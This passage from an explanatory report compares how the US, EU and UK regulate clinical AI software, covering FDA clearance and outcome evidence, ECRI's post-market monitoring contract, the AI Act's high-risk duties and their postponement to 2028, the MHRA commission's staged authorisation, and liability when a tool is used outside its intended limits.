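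The usual route to market, known as 510(k), helps to explain why few FDA-cleared AI devices have been tested for clinical benefits. The manufacturer has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, which focused mainly on accuracy.

The count of three may be too low, because the search could miss a trial that does not name the device, but even ten times that number would be only about 2% of devices. Not every device needs an outcome trial. If software only measures a heart chamber faster than a technician, evidence that the measurements are accurate may be enough.

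On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor AI-enabled devices in everyday use in US hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data, publish the results in a public web tool, and test selected devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. Hospitals that volunteer may already be better than average at monitoring AI, so the results may not represent small hospitals well. The contract also covers only devices, so it won't fill the gap for software that falls outside the device definition.

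Hospitals still have to act on the results. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advised buyers to work out how they would notice a failing device and who would have authority to switch it off.

### Needless barrier or weaker safeguard?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that such rules bring useful tools to patients sooner. The FDA links its discussion paper to the Trump administration's aim of speeding up medical innovation. Letting software give a single recommendation also makes clinical sense, because forcing it to list improbable diagnoses would waste doctors' attention and could mislead them.

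The opposing view is that existing safeguards are already too weak. Lunde argues that authorisation has outpaced clinical validation. According to TechTarget, the study recommends requiring manufacturers of moderate- and high-risk AI devices to register prospective trials before clearance.

Lunde's figures partly support both sides. If authorisation seldom requires evidence about patients' health, exempting a tool from it loses less evidence than one might expect. But FDA review still produces useful information. The agency's summary for the Bayesian Health monitor, for example, shows any hospital how often the device missed sepsis or falsely flagged it. The developer of exempt software may also publish test results, but the FDA does not check them first.

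The exemption seems reasonable when a doctor has time to look up the guideline behind the advice. The lack of any duty to report faults is much harder to defend. Reporting would cost developers far less than review before sale, and it would let hospitals learn from one another's failures.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

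### European duties and their new dates

The EU has no equivalent exclusion for advice that a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment decisions about individual patients is generally a device. Most such software needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale.

The manufacturer must also monitor the device after sale. It must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths, and any statistically significant increase in less serious ones. Such an increase could in principle reveal drift, but only if staff recognise the individual errors.

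The EU's AI Act adds further duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, automatic logging and human oversight, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes. Some of the duties fall on the manufacturer and others on the hospital:

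| Area | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Reduce risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | Follow the instructions for use |
| Logging | Build in automatic records of events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Assign competent, trained staff |
| Postmarket monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend unsafe use |

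The Act also requires a design that helps the people overseeing a system remain aware of automation bias, whereas the FDA uses automation bias to decide which tools to oversee. Hospitals' duties differ too. A European hospital that runs a high-risk tool against its instructions will be breaking the law, and one that gives a general-purpose chatbot a diagnostic purpose may take on the provider's duties. Like the US change plan, the Act allows systems that continue to learn to change without a new assessment, provided that the provider specified the changes at the first one.

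These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 amendments, in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to put off improving an older sepsis score, since leaving its design alone could keep it outside these requirements.

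One cause of the postponement was a delay in writing the technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Some general duties already apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that since 2 August 2026 chatbot providers have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, and that organisations using AI must support their staff's AI literacy.

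The duties for medical devices could still change before 2028. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent device rules can replace requirements in the AI Act. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes the proposal as a way to make compliance easier for manufacturers.

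### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain has its own device rules, while the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. Hospitals in England must also take account of national clinical safety standards.

In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence received 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents did not consider the current framework sufficient. People who respond to such calls often have a particular interest in the subject, so the figure does not measure public opinion.

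The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It proposes staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, then receive fuller authorisation after proving safe in real use. This comes close to an explicit safety envelope that expands as evidence of safety accumulates. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information about individual devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

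The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes only advisory recommendations and states that a government response will follow. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale now needed.

### Who is liable outside the limits

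Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so liability rests mostly on general principles. Using a tool outside its intended use tends to shift responsibility from the manufacturer towards the clinician and the hospital. In a US malpractice case, the main question is whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Off-label use is not automatically negligent, but ignoring a clear warning is hard to defend. A hospital can also be liable for its own decisions, such as switching on a tool in the wrong ward.

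The manufacturer may share liability if it encouraged the use, or should have foreseen it and failed to warn against it. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured patients will have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts will consider reasonably foreseeable use, so a manufacturer might not escape liability just by excluding an obvious misuse in its instructions.

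Suppose a hospital runs an adult sepsis score on every ward, and a low score for a 15-year-old contributes to a fatal delay. The hospital ignored the adults-only label, and the doctor may have relied too heavily on the score. But if the software had the patient's age and displayed a score anyway, the family could argue that the manufacturer should have blocked it. If the manufacturer had built in an age check and the hospital had switched it off, the case against the manufacturer would be much weaker.

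Doctors may face a greater risk of liability when they use software that falls outside the US definition of a medical device. Software is excluded only if its developer does not intend doctors to rely mainly on its recommendations. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, the developer can argue that this was never the intended use. The doctor could then be liable for missing an error that many colleagues would also have missed.
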